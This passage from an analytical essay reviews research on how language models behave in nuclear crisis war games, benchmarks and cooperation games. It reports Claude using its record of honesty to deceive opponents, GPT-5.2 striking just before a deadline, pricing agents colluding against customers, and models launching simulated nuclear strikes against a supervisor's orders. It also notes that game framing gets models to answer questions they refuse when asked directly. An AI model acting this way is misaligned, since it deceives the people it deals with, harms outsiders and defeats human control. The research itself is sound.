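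In 95% of the games, at least one side reached the level that Payne calls tactical nuclear use. The figure may overstate how often a side fired a nuclear weapon, because it also counts two threats against cities. Models reached all-out nuclear war three times. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 twice chose a lesser nuclear action that an accident escalated to all-out war.

No model chose any of the eight actions that involved a concession. The mildest action any of them took was to return its forces to where they stood before the crisis, which made up about 7% of choices. Threats seldom worked. After one side took a nuclear-level action, the other de-escalated only a quarter of the time.

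The three models behaved differently under the same rules. When Claude played itself, the game went nuclear on the fourth turn and ended on the seventh. When GPT-5.2 played itself, neither side went beyond announcing that it was considering nuclear weapons, and the game ran to its 40-turn limit. Against the other models, GPT-5.2 lost all four games that had no deadline but won six of the eight that had one. In one of these, it acted with restraint for most of 18 turns and then ordered several nuclear strikes on the 19th, just before the deadline.

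Claude used its reputation for honesty to gain an advantage over its opponents. At low levels of conflict, it did what it had announced 84% of the time. Once it was escalating seriously, 60 to 70% of its actions went further than it had announced, and its opponents failed to adjust. If a real state's AI behaved like this, rivals could learn little from its record of keeping small promises about whether it would keep a large one.

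These results don't show that newer models are more warlike than those of 2023. The nations in Rivera's simulation could trade and form partnerships in a world at peace, whereas those in Payne's began in a nuclear crisis with one enemy. The newer models did reason at length about their rivals' beliefs and reputations, but Payne asked them to do so on every turn.

### How far the rules drove the escalation

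Payne's rules rewarded escalation. Total territory was fixed, so one side's gain was the other's loss, and the side that took the more extreme action on a turn generally gained ground. A side with a big enough lead won outright. Threats against cities counted for much less until one side had used a nuclear weapon, which gave both sides a reason to use one.

The game did not reward both sides for keeping the peace, so it left out the main reason real rivals avoid war. Conceding only moved a model closer to losing, so the absence of concessions is weak evidence about how AI advisers would behave when both sides could gain from a deal.

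The briefings also gave the models reasons to escalate. One said that backing down would make allies defect, and another that "failure to act preemptively means certain destruction". Payne found that models talked about closing windows of opportunity in every game about a rising and a declining power. But in one of these games Claude explained that "the scenario explicitly states this opportunity may not come again", so it was repeating its instructions rather than working out the logic of preventive war by itself.

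We also can't attribute all of the change in GPT-5.2's behaviour to the deadlines, because the games with deadlines had different stories too, including an expected nuclear attack and a plot to overthrow the government. Payne acknowledges that he can't fully separate the two effects. Still, the rules didn't force anyone to escalate, as the quiet 40-turn game between two copies of GPT-5.2 shows.

### What models advise when nobody answers back

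A much larger test found far less support among models for using nuclear weapons. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 151 scenarios written by international relations experts. They varied which country the model advised and how the question described the danger, which produced 9,514 prompts. They put each prompt to every model five times, for a total of 380,560 answers.

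In the 76 scenarios about a crisis or war, every model recommended using nuclear weapons less than 2% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. Threats were more common, appearing in about 8% to 22% of answers, depending on the model. In scenarios about whether a country should acquire nuclear weapons, nearly every answer was no.

GPT-5.2 took part in both studies. In Payne's games with deadlines, it reached the level labelled tactical use every time. When Jensen and colleagues added sentences saying that the state's survival was at stake and that a strategic nuclear strike was possible, GPT-5.2 threatened or used nuclear weapons only about four percentage points more often. Alarming words alone therefore probably don't explain what it did in Payne's games. The many rounds against an opponent, the scoring and the approaching defeat may matter more, but nobody has tested them one at a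 time. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) comes closer to this, using controlled games to test the effects of the number of powers, how long they expect to deal with each other and whether they can talk.

The benchmark's multiple-choice format can also make models look less cooperative than they are. GLM-4.7 answered no 72% of the time when asked whether a state should cooperate with an arms control agreement. But in a small follow-up where all eight models could reject the listed options and write their own, they did so in 14 of 24 answers about arms control, and all 14 proposed cooperating on certain conditions. A and B would need that kind of agreement, but Payne's list of actions did not include it.

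### Repeated dealings and shared resources

In 2025 Payne and Baptiste Alloui-Cros had models make nearly 32,000 decisions in repeated prisoner's dilemmas. As Payne summarises the results, Google's Gemini exploited cooperative opponents and retaliated against those that betrayed it. OpenAI's models kept cooperating even with hostile players, which was disastrous for them. Anthropic's Claude adapted more flexibly. A peace that depends on both sides using a forgiving model could therefore fail if one side switched to another company's model.

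Sharing a resource is harder, because restraint by one user leaves more for the others to take. In *Cooperate or Collapse*, Giorgio Piatti and colleagues (2024) had five agents fish the same lake for up to 12 simulated months. The lake can hold 100 tonnes of fish, and the stock left after each month's fishing doubles, up to that limit. The agents can therefore take ten tonnes each every month without depleting the lake, but if they take 19 each, only five tonnes remain to reproduce. Of the 15 models tested, even the best sustained its resource in fewer than 54% of runs. Agents did better when the researchers prompted them to consider what would happen if everyone behaved as they did.

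In 2022, researchers at Meta tested Cicero, an AI that combined a language model with a separate planning program. It played against people in an online league for Diplomacy, a board game of alliances and betrayal, and over 40 games it scored more than twice the human average. Cicero clearly negotiated well for its own side, but the game has a limited number of territories to win, so a high score doesn't mean that the other players benefited from dealing with it.

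In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Swadesh Sistla and Max Kleiman-Weiner (2025) had language models write short programs to play games for them, and each could see the other's program. Some of the programs cooperated, but others were deceptive. Being able to read a rival's code therefore makes agreement possible but doesn't guarantee it, even when the code is short enough to understand.

### Cooperation at other people's expense

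Agents sometimes cooperate in ways that harm outsiders. Suppose two shops can each buy a product for $6, and 100 customers will each pay up to $10 for one and buy from the cheaper shop. Competition should push the price close to $6. If both shops charge $10, they split the customers and earn $200 each. A shop that cuts its price to $9 gets every customer and earns $300, but only until its rival responds. If each shop expects the other to respond, both may keep the price at $10, and the customers together pay $400 more than they would at $6.

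In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer (2024) told GPT-4 agents to set prices for competing firms and seek long-run profit. Without being told to collude, the agents settled on prices above the competitive level. Reminding them that a lower price usually sells more goods brought prices down, but not to the competitive level.

Each pricing agent was serving its owner well, so better alignment wouldn't have helped the customers. The owners might not be able to prevent the harm either, even if they wanted to. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, that an organisation can control all the agents in its own system, but not the other organisations' agents they deal with. Preventing failures in those dealings takes shared rules or public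 authorities.

Agents could keep prices high but couldn't share a lake. One likely reason is that five agents shared the lake, and taking too much for a few months could end the game, whereas two sellers can punish each other and recover. If so, cooperation will come most easily to a few powers that deal with each other constantly. A and B might then keep the peace by agreeing to terms that leave C, or a harmless small country, worse off.

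### What the models believed and whom they served

A model that thinks it is playing a game has no reason to treat a nuclear attack as mass murder. Rivera and colleagues told their models that actions would have real-world consequences and didn't mention a simulation. It is unclear whether models from 2023 believed this. Payne's models led countries called State Alpha and State Beta, and Claude's remark about "the scenario" suggests that it recognised that it was in an exercise.

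How a question is framed can determine whether a model answers it. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) describes a contest in which only one side has nuclear weapons and the other can't retaliate. The researchers scripted nine rounds of rising tension and let nine models choose the last move. Several models, Claude Sonnet in particular, refused to answer when asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike, but all nine took part when the same decision was presented as a move in an academic game. Experiments that need models to take part may therefore measure how they behave in fiction.

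It is also unclear whose wishes the models were following. Payne gave all three models the same descriptions of the two leaders, and each model kept its own style whichever leader it played. The descriptions left room for more than one strategy, but much of the difference in style must have come from the models themselves. Jensen and colleagues note that some models recommend a nuclear strike far less often when they reason in Japanese than in English. A government's interests don't change with the language its adviser uses, so this looks more like an effect of training data than of loyalty.

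Payne suspects that GPT-5.2's restraint comes from training that rewards harmless answers, though he can't confirm this from outside OpenAI. A state that wanted a strictly intent-aligned AI might remove such restraint. GPT-4-Base never had that training, and about 7% of its actions were nuclear attacks. But it was also bad at following instructions, so its behavior is weak evidence of how an obedient military AI would act.

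*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) reports that Xu and colleagues tested 12 models in 2025 and found that they could launch simulated nuclear strikes against a supervisor's orders. This finding matters a great deal for anyone considering using these models now, but it is weak evidence about a world in which alignment works, where the AI would have obeyed the supervisor.

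### Whether a person would have approved

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that people will stay in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. If they keep to this, a model's choice in a war game is closer to a recommendation than an attack, because a leader would still decide whether to follow it.

People may well be more cautious than the models. Rivera and colleagues say that human players in similar war games tend to de-escalate more, but neither their game nor Payne's had human players. Max Lamparth and colleagues compared models directly with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. Payne describes the models as significantly more aggressive than the experts, while Jensen and colleagues say only that the models *can* be more aggressive and that their answers change with the scenario. That crisis had no nuclear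 options, so the study doesn't show whether experts would have approved the strikes in Payne's games.

A leader's approval is also a weaker safeguard if the model's advice varies by chance. In the crisis scenarios of Jensen and colleagues, a model gave the same answer all five times to only 43% of prompts. For 24%, it recommended a nuclear threat or strike in some runs and something non-nuclear in others. A president who asked once might hear a confident case for threatening nuclear war, unaware that the same model could have recommended a non-nuclear response if asked again. Asking several times would reveal the inconsistency, but a leader who believed missiles were on the way might not take the time.
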